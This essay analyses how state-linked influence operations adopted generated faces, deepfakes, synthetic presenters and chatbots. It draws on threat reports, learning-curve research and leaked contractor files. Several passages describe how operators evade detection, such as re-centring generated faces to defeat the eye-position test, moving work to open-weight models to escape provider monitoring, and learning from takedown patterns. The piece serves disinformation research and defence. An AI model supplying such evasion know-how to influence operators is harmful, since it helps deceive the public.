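The first large use of generated faces that researchers knew of came to light in December 2019, when Facebook removed a network called The Beauty of Life. DFRLab and Graphika found dozens of fake accounts with generated faces in the network and named the operation Fake Face Swarm. It was connected to the Epoch Media Group, which is not a state body. Reuters' *AI use rising in influence campaigns online, but impact limited* reports that the security firm Mandiant had found numerous political campaigns using AI-generated content such as profile pictures since 2019, some aligned with governments. The earliest state-linked cases with a firm date are from mid-2020.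 PeaceData's invented editors appeared on Facebook with generated faces that May, and Spamouflage's commenters had them by July.

By September 2020, Graphika said the use of GAN-generated faces "has exploded in the last year" (The Next Web, 2020). The first published share came at the end of 2022, when *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) reported that more than two-thirds of the networks Meta had removed that year included accounts with faces probably made by a GAN. That figure covers commercial and domestic networks as well as foreign states, and it presumably includes networks where only a few accounts had such faces. It is still the clearest evidence of routine use for any of the four tools.

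Every picture the website produced had eyes at almost the same coordinates, whatever the person's age or sex. This happened because the developers of the model behind the site trained it on Flickr portraits that they had first rotated and cropped so that the eyes always fell in the same place. The model learned that position along with other features of faces.

Nimmo, François and colleagues showed how to use this in *Spamouflage Goes to America*, a Graphika report from August 2020. They took eight profile pictures from accounts that had commented on the same video, made them partly transparent and overlaid them. The hair and backgrounds blurred together, but the eyes coincided. One centred face is weak evidence, because plenty of people centre their own portraits. But if one genuine profile picture in ten had its eyes in the right spot, the chance that eight unrelated ones all did would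 be one in 100 million. The one in ten is invented, but the result would be tiny for any plausible figure. The test is powerful because it uses the whole group, and operators choosing pictures one at a time would have had no particular reason to notice the problem.

The faces had other flaws, such as mismatched earrings, glasses with different arms, and smeared backgrounds. These varied from picture to picture, so a careful operator could keep refreshing until a face without them appeared, but the eyes were always in the same position.

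Graphika warned in the same report that better GANs might soon make its test obsolete, but the test still worked more than three years later. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, used eye placement to help identify 1,420 Twitter accounts with GAN faces. The accounts were spreading scams and spam and amplifying coordinated messages.

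### Why operators kept using them

More than two years after Graphika's report, the share of networks using these faces was above two-thirds, even though newspapers and researchers had described the flaw in detail. Ignorance may explain some of this, but operators also had a sensible reason to use the faces. Nimmo and Agranovich suggest that they were a defence against outside researchers, who often expose a fake account by finding the source of its photo. A generated face has no original to find, so it was an improvement for operators whose earlier accounts had been caught using someone else's portrait, even with the flaw in the eyes.

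The flaw also mattered only if somebody checked for it. East Idaho News' *Now fake Facebook accounts are using fake faces* noted in 2019 that experts could spot the signs on close inspection but that regular Facebook users probably would not. Meta, which removes networks for their behaviour, wasn't relying on the faces to catch them. In the PeaceData case, Graphika's overlay of six faces served as confirmation after a tip from the FBI.

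Some operators may not have chosen the faces. Several of the accounts that promoted Spamouflage's videos also posted in Turkish and Arabic and advertised bitcoin and online gambling, and Graphika thought the network might have bought or rented these accounts. If so, the faces came with the accounts, along with any flaws the seller hadn't fixed, just as the four naming patterns had come with the mail.ru accounts in 2011.

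At least one group tried to do better. Meta (2022) linked a network that posed as locals in the Middle East and Central Asia to individuals associated with the US military, and noted that some of the network's accounts used generated faces. Graphika found a more elaborate picture in what appears to be the same activity, which it calls Unheard Voice. The operators had put a generated face on a body from a 2012 blog post about business fashion, in front of a photograph from the University of Baghdad's website. Moving and resizing the face shifted the eyes from their usual position. Graphika's analysts had to notice that the man seemed to be floating, trace the body and the background separately, and re-centre the face before the overlay worked again.

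That counts as operator learning because no better model was involved. But Graphika judged the method too laborious for a large operation, and most operators seem to have agreed.

Diffusion models such as Midjourney and DALL-E ended the test's usefulness. They make an image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step, and they let the user describe the person and the setting. DFRLab found a mixture of GAN and diffusion faces in a network that promoted the president of the COP28 climate summit in late 2023. In early 2024 it found more than 100 accounts with lifelike diffusion portraits in a campaign by STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm funded by Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, while another of the firm's campaigns still used GAN faces.

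The new portraits had new flaws. Midjourney offers four versions of a picture at a time, and STOIC's operators used several versions of the same man on supposedly unrelated accounts. DFRLab pointed out that finding two or three such near-identical portraits is a good reason to suspect there are more. Portraits on other accounts had odd fingers or studio lighting, and one network's showed clothing on which the model had misspelled "Trump". The operators of a pro-Russian campaign in Moldova left DALL-E's watermark in the corner. The old faces also remained in use, and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy described Spamouflage's use of them as continuous.

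### Deepfake video and synthetic presenters

A deepfake is a video or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Free face-swapping software began circulating in early 2018, and warnings about its political use followed almost at once. Bradshaw and colleagues found few examples of political deception with deepfakes in 2019 and 2020. Crude editing was effective enough, as when somebody altered a video of Argentina's security minister, Patricia Bullrich, before the country's 2019 election to make her look drunk.

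The first famous wartime deepfake appeared on 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers posted it on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. It showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The head didn't fit the body, which hardly moved, and the voice sounded wrong. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake was likely, and Zelensky quickly responded with a real video. Nobody has publicly proved who made the fake, but it probably came from Russia.

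The lag for deepfake video was about four years, over twice as long as for generated faces. A convincing deepfake in 2022 required footage of the target, some skill and a lot of computing time, while generating a face required only a web browser. The operators also needed to show people the video while they would still believe it, so they hacked a television channel.

Synthetic presenters, a more modest use of similar technology, are ready-made digital people who read out a script the operator types. Synthesia, a British company, had sold this service for training and marketing videos since about 2020. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, reported that Spamouflage had used it in late 2022 for two videos from a made-up outlet called Wolf News. Graphika had not previously seen a state-aligned operation use video of AI-generated people.

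Graphika's analysts first took the presenters for paid actors, because an operation in Pakistan had hired commercial script readers for fake news reports in 2021. A reverse image search then found the same man and woman in advertisements around the world. In one, for a freight broker, the male presenter introduces himself as Mr Cruise and says he is an avatar. The presenters were easy to trace because every customer could choose from the same avatars, and anyone who searched for the faces would find them in unrelated advertisements.

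Subscriptions started at $30 a month and a video took minutes to make. Synthesia said that it screened content and did not tolerate political material, but its screening evidently did not stop these two videos. Once someone had shown that the method worked, it was very easy to copy. Within weeks, Graphika saw unidentified actors using the same tools to make videos about Burkina Faso.

Fake accounts shared the two Wolf News videos, but neither reached 300 views. The presenters looked fine at first glance, but their scripts were full of grammatical errors. Spamouflage had made similar mistakes for years. In its English videos of 2020, an automated voice pronounced "U.S." as "us" and "applications" as "apply-cations". One caption read "Trump sinaction" instead of "Trump's inaction", and footage of police violence in America included a British officer with a Union Jack on his vest.

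Spamouflage's operators moved quickly. In August 2020 they published a video attacking an American technology policy less than 36 hours after the State Department had announced it. They adopted generated faces within about 18 months of the website's launch, and were the first known state-aligned users of synthetic presenters. Before the 2024 US election, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found, they used one AI-generated person both as the face of an X account and as the narrator of videos. Yet the lip movements and scripts remained poor, and having a native speaker read each script once would have helped more than any of the new software. Over these four years, Spamouflage provides the best evidence that operators can adopt a tool quickly without using it well.

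It is harder to say when video became routine, but about 2024 is a reasonable estimate from scattered cases. *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited* (Cantos, Riddell and Revelli, 2023) reported that influence operators were increasingly using AI-generated images and video. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, Operation Overload promoted a fake feature film, *Olympics Has Fallen*, with an impersonation of Tom Cruise. By late 2025, five of the nine campaigns in Graphika's review involved synthetic voices or altered video.

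The flaws in the lips and voice have lasted well beyond that, and the fake accuser in the Talarico video of October 2026 had both. The stock-presenter flaw is disappearing sooner, because operators can now generate a person no other customer has used, as ANO Dialog's operators did for Armenia.

### What the dates can support

The table gives the dates, with the time since the tool became available in brackets.

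| Tool | Available to the public | First documented state-linked use | Routine use | Telltale flaw stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bots | 2006 | December 2011, sponsor unproven (5 years); Internet Research Agency by 2014 (8 years) | 2014–15 in Russia (8–9 years) | Not yet: copied posts and sudden bursts still exposed accounts in 2026 (20 years) |
| Generated faces | Early 2019 | May 2020 (over 1 year) | 2022 at the latest (under 4 years) | From late 2023, as operators changed tools (about 5 years) |
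| Deepfake video | Early 2018 | March 2022, sponsor unproven (4 years) | About 2024 (6 years) | Not by October 2026 (over 8 years) |
| Synthetic presenters | About 2020 | Late 2022 (about 2 years) | No good date | Partly, by 2026 (about 6 years) |

With the earlier date for bots, the four lags to first use range from just over one year to five, with a median of about three. The lags were related more to the effort a tool required than to when it appeared. Generated faces needed no skill and spread fastest, while deepfakes needed the most skill and took four years, even though their software appeared earlier. Bots don't fit this pattern well because they were technically easy, but part of their delay was probably because Twitter had few users worth influencing in 2006.

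Four cases can't support much more than that. If a fifth tool were drawn from the same pool, there would be a 40% chance that its lag fell outside the range of the first four, because it would have a one-in-five chance of being the shortest and a one-in-five chance of being the longest. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but they are not. Three involve synthetic images of people, and two involve Spamouflage, with Graphika supplying much of the evidence for both.

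Investigators find operations late, which makes the lags look longer than they were. But the list includes only tools that operators adopted, which makes adoption look faster than it was. Any tools they ignored or have yet to discover would have longer lags, or no lag to measure if they are never adopted. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

The last column is the most relevant to sloppiness, but its evidence is the weakest. Only generated faces have a reasonable end date, and even there the old flaw still exposes operators who have not switched. For bots and deepfakes, the column gives only a minimum duration, so a simple average would be too low. Publicity alone did not end the flaw in any of the four cases. Researchers explained the eye test in 2020, but most operators carried on until a better image generator came along. This suggests that better tools did more than operator learning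 to remove visible mistakes, though Unheard Voice shows that a determined team could remove some of them by hand.

### How language models differ

Language models may have a different timetable from generated faces, though a loose comparison gives little reason to think that operators adopted chatbots several times faster. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, Mandiant had seen only one example of influence operators even mentioning AI-generated text or language models, according to CyberScoop's *Online influence operators continue fine-tuning use of AI to deceive their targets*. Three years later, Meta found generative AI of some kind in every covert network it reported. That was a little under four years after ChatGPT's release, and generated faces took almost exactly as long to reach two-thirds of Meta's removed networks. The comparison is loose because "generative AI" includes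 images and use may have reached both levels earlier.

The larger differences are in how well operators can use the tools. A chatbot takes less skill than anything in the table except the face website, ThisPersonDoesNotExist, and unlike that website it takes instructions. An operator who knows that long dashes look suspicious can ask for text without them, while the website gave users no way to move the eyes in a face.

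Chatbots also change faster than earlier tools did. The face website's images kept the same eye position when it moved to an improved model, StyleGAN2, but chatbot providers replace their models every few months. A habit learned on the old model, such as editing out a particular phrase, may no longer help, so a team's experience is less useful than it was with bots.

How long a flaw lasts also depends on whether anyone has a reason to fix it. The face website had no reason to change the fixed eye position, because visitors saw one face at a time and had nothing to complain about. AI providers work on machine-sounding prose because their paying customers dislike it. Flaws that annoy ordinary users should therefore disappear much sooner than the fixed eye position did. Flaws that show only when someone compares hundreds of accounts bother only investigators, and could last as long as the eye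 position did.

Chatbots have a disadvantage for operators that the face website did not, because the provider can read their requests. The website gave out portraits without needing to know what they were for.

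## How do organizations improve with a new tool, and do covert ones?

The history of bots and generated faces gives a rough idea of how long operators take to pick up a tool. Most research on how quickly teams improve after that comes from factories. Researchers usually describe the improvement with a learning curve, in which each unit an organization makes costs less than the one before, and the savings shrink as experience builds up.

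The standard learning-curve equation is y = a·x^(−b), where x is the number of units made so far, y is the cost of the latest one, a is the cost of the first, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^(−b), called the progress ratio, whether the organization goes from 10 units to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. With b = 0.32 the ratio is 80%, so every doubling cuts the cost by a fifth. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) reports that a curve of about 80% was the usual finding for fighters, bombers and transport planes. Makers of memory chips averaged about the same between 1974 and 1992.

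The equation can also describe errors. Suppose a team has published 100 articles, makes 10 errors per 100, and is on an 80% curve. To get down to 1 error per 100, it must double its cumulative output about 10.3 times, because 0.8^10.3 is about 0.1. That is a nearly 1,300-fold increase, to about 128,000 articles, which would take 35 years at ten articles a day.

| Progress ratio | Growth in output needed to halve errors | Growth in output needed to cut errors from 10 to 1 |
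|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.8 times | 88 times |
| 80% | 8.6 times | about 1,300 times |
| 90% | 96 times | about 3.8 million times |

Nobody seems to have measured the progress ratio of an influence operation, and the table shows how much this ratio matters. A forecast that used the 80% ratio from aircraft factories would be off by a factor of thousands if the true ratio were 90%.

### Cheap output, expensive checking

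Generative AI makes it easy to produce a lot of content. A team that publishes 1,000 articles a day reaches 128,000 in about four months. But volume alone doesn't make an operation good at using the tool, since the most prolific operations don't make the fewest mistakes.

DCWeekly, an early site in John Mark Dougan's network, published nearly 23,000 articles. On an 80% learning curve, where the error rate falls by 20% each time output doubles, a team would cut its error rate to about a sixth between its 100th article and its 23,000th. Yet in 2025 Graphika was still finding AI prompts in articles from the network, also known as CopyCop. Nobody has counted them, so the error rate may have fallen a good deal, but mistakes that any proofreader would catch were still getting through.

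The likely reason is that operators learned nothing from the practice. An aircraft worker quickly finds out when a panel doesn't fit, but an operator who publishes an article with a prompt left in it finds out only if somebody reads the page and tells him. If only checked articles count as experience, a team that generates 1,000 a day and checks ten learns from only ten, and would again need 35 years.

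A smooth learning curve overstates how hard some mistakes are to fix. Once someone notices that refusals are being posted, a few lines of code, written in an afternoon, can block every comment containing "As an AI language model". Removing long dashes took one instruction to the chatbot. The curve suits errors of judgement, such as having an invented editor post at an implausible hour or make a joke that doesn't fit the character. Much of what looks like slow learning may be the time before anyone notices a mistake that is easy to fix.

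### How much of the improvement is learning?

Even in factories, costs that fall as output grows are not clear evidence of learning. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that T. P. Wright, whose 1936 paper on airframes is the classic source, was careful not to call the result a learning curve. Costs may fall because workers learn, but also because better machines arrive while output is growing. Lower costs can also increase output, since a cheaper product sells more.

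The Second World War helps to separate these causes, because governments' need for weapons had little to do with their price. Growing experience and the passage of time each account for roughly half of the fall in costs in that period. The split resembles the one between operator learning and tool improvement. AI models have been improving much faster than machine tools did in the 1940s, so better tools probably account for more than half of the improvement in influence operations.

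According to Hirschmann's article, operations paced by people improve faster with experience than those paced by machines. Assembly, which people pace, makes up about three quarters of the direct labour in building an airframe, and the learning curve is flatter where that proportion is lower. When a chatbot writes, translates and illustrates an article, the operator only has to choose the topic and paste in the result. That probably leaves less for practice to improve, apart from how well the operator checks the output.

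Averages also hide large differences between organizations. Argote and Epple (1990), in *Learning Curves in Manufacturing*, found that some organizations make large productivity gains while others learn little or nothing. They attribute the variation to forgetting, staff turnover, economies of scale, and knowledge transferred from other products or organizations. Lapré also describes learning curves that differ between units of the same firm. A single curve for "Russian operators" or "Chinese operators" would therefore average over teams that may have very little in common.

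### Forgetting

An organization can also lose what it has learned. The usual way to model this is to replace cumulative output with a stock of knowledge, K. Each month the organization keeps a share λ of its old stock and adds that month's output, q:

K(this month) = λ·K(last month) + q

If λ is 1, nothing is lost and K is cumulative output. If λ is below 1, K levels off at q/(1 − λ). An organization that loses a quarter of its knowledge every month never has more than four months' worth of experience, however long it operates. On an 80% curve, a team that makes 10 errors per 100 after its first month would never get below 6.4. With a loss of 5% a month, the limit is 20 months' worth of experience, and errors settle at about 3.8 per 100.

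So it matters a lot which figure is right. The best-known estimates come from American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during World War II. Early estimates were close to the pessimistic case, with around a quarter of accumulated knowledge lost each month. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from primary sources at the National Archives and found much slower forgetting. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no forgetting, and the firm's learning sped up with experience.

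An influence operation that writes articles and invents experts is more like an architecture practice than a shipyard. But the architects presumably used similar design methods throughout the seven years, whereas operators have to relearn part of their job whenever a provider replaces its model. Chipmakers had a similar problem with each new generation of memory chips. Experience with one generation noticeably helped with the next in only two of seven cases, and then only slightly.

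Staff turnover is the most obvious cause of forgetting, though researchers have had trouble showing that it lowers productivity. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) suggest why in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, a study of production at a car assembly plant. The plant learned through its workers, but most of the knowledge ended up in its systems for measuring and improving productivity, so it remained when people moved on.

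A covert organization can do the same only by writing things down, which is dangerous. Sneer Review's performance review and Dark Clark's reports on hiring and pay are the sort of records a well-run company keeps. Operators who keep such records, and polish them with ChatGPT, remember more of what they learn but also expose more of their work.

### Knowing enough to learn

Some organizations cannot use a lesson even when someone gives it to them. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that the ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it depends mostly on what an organization already knows. They start with individuals, citing an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned Lisp much more effectively than students who started with Lisp, partly because the Pascal students understood what the concepts were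 for.

Their own test used 1,719 business units in 318 American firms. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to be able to understand other people's, they should spend more on it where outside knowledge is harder to absorb. The results roughly matched this prediction. Firms spent a larger share of sales on research in industries where basic sciences such as physics and chemistry mattered more, while applied sciences, whose results are closer to a firm's needs, had a slightly negative effect. The evidence is indirect because it measures spending and not how much firms learned.

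The theory fits the garbled English of the Burke Institute's Telegram profile rather well, since someone who doesn't know English well has little reason to suspect that a sentence needs checking. Chatbots have reduced how much English an operator must know to write it well far more than how much they must know to notice when it is bad.

Cohen and Levinthal also describe "lockout", in which an organization that doesn't invest early in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it can't tell which developments matter and so sees no reason to start. This seems less of a danger with chatbots, since a latecomer in 2026 can begin with a better model than early adopters had and type in plain language. Lockout is more plausible for the skills around the chatbot, such as running believable personas for years.

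An organization can also buy the skill, but Cohen and Levinthal think this has limits when the work has to fit closely with everything else the organization does. New technical staff take considerable time to become useful, because much of what they need to know is specific to the firm and nobody has written it down. So hiring a contractor can get a sponsor a finished article or video quickly, but it doesn't teach the sponsor's own staff to judge whether the work is any good.

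### Why some states and groups adopt late

Political scientist Michael Horowitz has asked a similar question about armed forces. His 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains the spread of military innovations by how much money they require and how much an organization must change to use them. A review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* summarizes the cases. Carrier warfare required a great deal of money and organizational change, so most navies never attempted it and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. The battleship *Dreadnought* made existing fleets obsolete, which helped Germany gain on Britain because Germany had no large old fleet to rebuild or abandon.

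Horowitz measures how hard change is for a particular military by how it defines its main task, how much of its budget it spends on experiments, and its organizational age. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz counts that age from a change of regime or a major defeat rather than from the military's founding, reasoning that such shocks clear away old habits.

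By this reasoning, using a chatbot to draft posts should spread fast, because it costs little and leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Rebuilding an operation around AI should spread slowly and start with young teams. The record so far fits this, since operators now use generative AI routinely but have mostly added it to their existing workflows.

Horowitz's most relevant evidence on covert groups, which is also his most contested, concerns suicide attacks. The tactic costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits and trains. His *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* covers all terrorist groups, including those that never adopted it. Among religiously motivated groups, very young ones were likely to adopt it, and the probability dropped sharply with age. Three leading groups from before the 1980s, the PLO, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt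 it in the short or medium term. Of these, only Fatah, the PLO's main faction, ever did, almost two decades late, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008).

Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, reworked this case, corrected what they saw as flaws in the research design, and concluded that it doesn't support Horowitz's theory. They think tactical incentives matter, meaning how badly a group needs a way around a technologically superior enemy. If they are right, an old and successful group may be able to change but see no need to. Training or new staff will help influence operators if they lack capacity, as Horowitz's theory suggests, but if they lack incentive, their sloppiness will last until someone faces consequences for being caught.

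### Ordinary workers with chatbots

Companies that use generative AI openly are a useful comparison because they have conditions for learning that operators often lack. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom got a tool that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Newer and weaker agents gained most, and agents with the tool and two months' experience did about as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The best agents gained little, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

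The tool also improved the support agents' English, particularly for those working abroad. When it went down, agents who had used it for a while still did better than they had before, so they had learned some of what it advised. This is close to the best an influence operator could expect from a chatbot. But the support company could see whether each customer's problem had been solved, while influence operators rarely know whether a reader believed them.

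Gains across a whole economy were much smaller. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024 and found that chatbot users saved around 3% of their working time. Models have improved a lot since, so the figure is probably too low for 2026.

People are also poor judges of their own progress with these tools. In early 2025 the evaluator METR had 16 experienced software developers do 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is specific to the tools of that time, but the misjudgement may well persist with newer ones.

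### Learning in secret

Researchers have found that covert organizations learn a good deal but also face many obstacles to learning. In RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction*, Jackson and colleagues (2005) studied five violent groups, including the Provisional IRA and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. They break learning into acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing information. A group that fails at any one of these doesn't improve. The operation against Sanae Takaichi probably failed at distribution, since its corrected hashtag didn't reach every account.

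Secrecy makes that sort of failure more likely. Michael Kenney's *From Pablo to Osama* (2007), which draws on interviews with Colombian drug traffickers and the officials who pursued them, describes networks that split their work into cells so that no one person can betray the rest. This also keeps lessons from spreading between cells. But small networks with few managers can change a route or a method quickly. After police broke up the big Medellín and Cali organizations in the 1990s, many smaller ones carried on the trade.

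Kenney also distinguishes technical knowledge, which fits in a manual, from practical skill, which comes only from doing the work. In *"Dumb" yet deadly* (2010) he found poor security habits among militants in Britain and Spain, even though instructions were easy to get online. Horowitz reports that al-Qaeda had money and committed members in the 1990s but still sent operatives to Hezbollah to learn in person. Polo, in *How Terrorism Spreads*, finds that ethnic militant groups copy the choices of groups with which they share grievances and geography. An influence operator probably learns best from a former colleague at another contractor.

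Contractors can spread lessons or block them, depending on ownership. Darr, Argote and Epple, in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 Pennsylvania pizza stores from the same chain, owned by ten different franchisees, for a year and a half. Costs fell with experience, but the knowledge faded quickly, and it passed only between stores with the same owner. A sponsor that spreads work across rival firms is in much the same position as the pizza chain. Doppelgänger and ANO Dialog had outsourced to the same contractor, so lessons from one could reach the other.

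Operators get limited information from takedowns. An operator whose account disappears learns that something was wrong, but not whether it was the IP address, the profile photo or the posting hours. When Meta removes a whole network at once, it removes careful and careless accounts alike, so the operator can't compare accounts that survived with accounts that didn't. If X removes accounts for posting around the clock, operators can learn more easily from those removals, because the accounts that pause overnight survive.

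The best quantitative evidence on covert groups comes from insurgents and takes the form of a learning curve. In *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity* (2011), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues studied the gaps between days on which insurgents killed coalition soldiers in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq. The nth gap roughly follows τ(n) = τ(1)·n^(−b), which is the factory equation with time in place of cost. With b = 0.32, the tenth gap would be about half the first.

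They interpret b as describing a race between the insurgents and the army opposing them, in which attacks speed up only if the insurgents pull ahead, rather than as the insurgents' skill. More recruits or money could have the same effect as better methods. Still, the idea of a race applies to influence operations. Operators may improve every year while investigators catch them just as often, because investigators are improving too, so a steady detection rate wouldn't show that operators had learned nothing.

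### Do threat reports teach operators?

Published reports might show operators exactly what they got wrong, as factory work does for a worker. Researchers worry about this, and Thomas and colleagues withheld the four naming patterns behind the 2011 bot attack for that reason. In several publicly documented cases, operators had time to react after a flaw became known.

| What became public | When | What happened next |
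|---|---|---|
| Generated faces all have their eyes in the same place | August 2020 | More than two thirds of the networks Meta removed in 2022 had such faces |
| An operation posted a chatbot's refusal as a comment | May 2024 | No similar case in OpenAI's 2026 reports |
| OpenAI reads suspicious users' prompts and publishes what it finds | From May 2024 | Several operations were still giving ChatGPT internal reports in 2026 |
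| Storm-1516 made up an accusation by a former student of Tim Walz | October 2024 | It used the same plot against James Talarico in October 2026 |
| A food scientist "wrote" an article on migration for the Burke Institute | August 2026 | Somebody replaced the name within two days |

Only the last case is clearly a correction in response to a report, and it was about the smallest one possible. The refusals may have vanished because models changed how they refuse. In the other three cases, operators carried on for two years or more after the flaw became public. The Takaichi hashtag, which nobody had publicly criticized, improved in about three weeks. The most important factor seems to be whether one person can fix the mistake without asking anyone else to work differently. Changing a name takes a minute, but keeping reports off ChatGPT requires everyone who writes them to give up a convenience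 every day.

Selection bias makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the operators, because it omits anyone who reacted to OpenAI's first report by moving their paperwork to an open-weight model. The true effect of the reports must be larger than it appears in the table, and for security lapses it could be much larger.

Reports probably also spread knowledge that operators then fail to use. The Chinese team behind Data Center Bandwagon wrote sound advice about mistakes that platforms have publicly described for years, though it may have worked the advice out for itself. Its posts on X were still poor, which fits Kenney's distinction between manuals and practice. Chipmakers could study their rivals' products freely, but they still learned about three times as much from each unit they made themselves as from each unit another firm made.

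A company that publishes threat reports could test whether publicizing an operation's flaws leads operators to fix them sooner. It could publish a random half of the flaws it finds, share the rest privately with other platforms, and compare how quickly the operators fix each half. During the test, readers of the public report would know less, including the small research groups and newspapers that rely on it to find the next operation.

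## Why do sponsors keep paying for poor work?

Some of the mistakes that expose influence operations would take an afternoon to fix, yet operators have left them in place for years. One explanation is that sponsors have never asked for anything better. An official in Moscow or Beijing can't easily tell whether a voter in Leipzig has changed her mind, so he pays for things that operators can count, such as comments, videos and accounts. Checking a comment takes time that could go into writing the next one. If so, operators improve whatever their superiors measure, and a mistake that doesn't lower the reported figure can persist indefinitely. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, because sponsors can't see how well operators are working.

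The argument is plausible, but outsiders would like it to be true of a clumsy adversary. Testing it requires internal documents, and a fair number have become public since 2024, some through operators' prompts to ChatGPT and others through leaks from a Russian contractor.

### What operators tell their superiors

According to OpenAI, the Chinese user who had ChatGPT polish status reports on "cyber special operations" told superiors that fewer than 150 of the unit's 50,000 or more posts on Western platforms had received more than 300 shares or comments. Less than 0.3% of the posts therefore met a fairly low threshold for success.

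These figures don't fit the simplest version of the argument. Somebody in the unit counted engagement as well as output, told a superior the result, and reported that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts within days. A unit trying to hide its failures would have left both figures out. Perhaps the unit considered the 150 posts a success, or perhaps its superiors cared more about something else. The user described millions of posts on Chinese networks and only tens of thousands on foreign ones, so the foreign work may have been a sideline. The people doing it may have formed their habits policing opinion at home, where they write in their own language and the authorities can delete opposing views.

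The performance review from Sneer Review, another Chinese operation, fits the argument better. By OpenAI's description, it covered timelines, target platforms and account upkeep, starting with instructions to log into each account and check that it worked. All of these concern the operators' work rather than its effect on readers. The same operators posted a video smearing the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch and used ChatGPT to write 220 comments for it. The video showed 199 comments. A superior who judged the video by its comments would have seen what looked like a lively discussion, mostly written by the operators, so measuring engagement instead of output would not have revealed much.

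Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina, was a for-hire operation with no known state sponsor, but its instructions are unusually specific. Each fake account had to post 20 times a day, and the operator in Pakistan had to send daily progress updates. If that operator ran 23 accounts, the number a member of Venezuela's disinformation teams could reportedly manage, the quota would be 460 posts a day, or about one a minute over an eight-hour day. A second set of instructions explained how to make the accounts look convincing, so whoever was in charge wanted some quality, but the quota left little time for it.

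### The Social Design Agency's numbers

The fullest internal record comes from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind Doppelgänger, whose files reached journalists in 2024. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes a project aimed at Germany and France with quotas of 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. The agency claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. Its records list eight commentators and one bot-farm operator. To write everything themselves, the commentators would each have had to post about 35,000 comments a day, so either bots produced nearly all of them or somebody made up the number. Officials who received the figure learned almost nothing about whether anyone had read the comments.

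The agency also set targets that look like outcomes. It would consider its German project a success if the far-right Alternative for Germany polled at 20%. In France it wanted 20% for the National Rally, although its candidate, Marine Le Pen, had already won 23% in the first round of the 2022 presidential election. After the European elections of June 2024, the agency's analysts noted the right's gains and declared a "serious success" on social media. They also warned that far-right victories might not help Russia, since Italy's Giorgia Meloni firmly supports Ukraine. The analysts could evidently think critically about politics, but they don't seem to have asked how much their own work had contributed to those gains.

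The agency's targets gave no one a reason to write better comments. It could meet one kind of target however bad the comments were, and even good comments would barely have helped it meet the other.

A second leak, in 2026, included the agency's plans for that year. *Projects 2026*, a translation on the blog of Khodorkovsky, the exiled Russian businessman and Kremlin opponent, lists eight projects with monthly targets. A fake think tank with four websites was to publish 230 texts, 500 images and 300 social media posts a month. A French video project was to make 90 clips and adapt them for six platforms, which the planners counted as 540 videos. Nearly all the targets are for the amount of material produced. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on leaked files, also mentions goals for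 traffic and engagement. Those would be better measures, but the agency has a bot farm that could inflate them.

### When getting caught counts as success

Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the 2024 files and found that the agency was proud of being exposed. In a podcast by Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024), *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid*, he describes a spreadsheet listing 163 press reports about its work. Some internal reports boast about exposure before giving any figures on what the staff had done. The first sentence of a promotional video for the Presidential Administration mentions the name Doppelgänger, which came from that exposure. Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience was its client. He adds that Cold War intelligence officers also overstated how easily they could measure their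 effects, and later admitted doing so for money and promotions.

Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) of Lund University similarly found, in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had used countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. Like Rid, they worked from about 3,000 leaked documents, so their agreement with him adds less than it would with different evidence.

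If Rid is right, a mistake that leads to exposure does the agency little harm and may even help, since a fake site that nobody notices produces no press clippings. But people write client reports to impress the client, so any complaints about quality would probably appear in other documents. Rid also had to infer who some documents were for, because many lack dates or headers.

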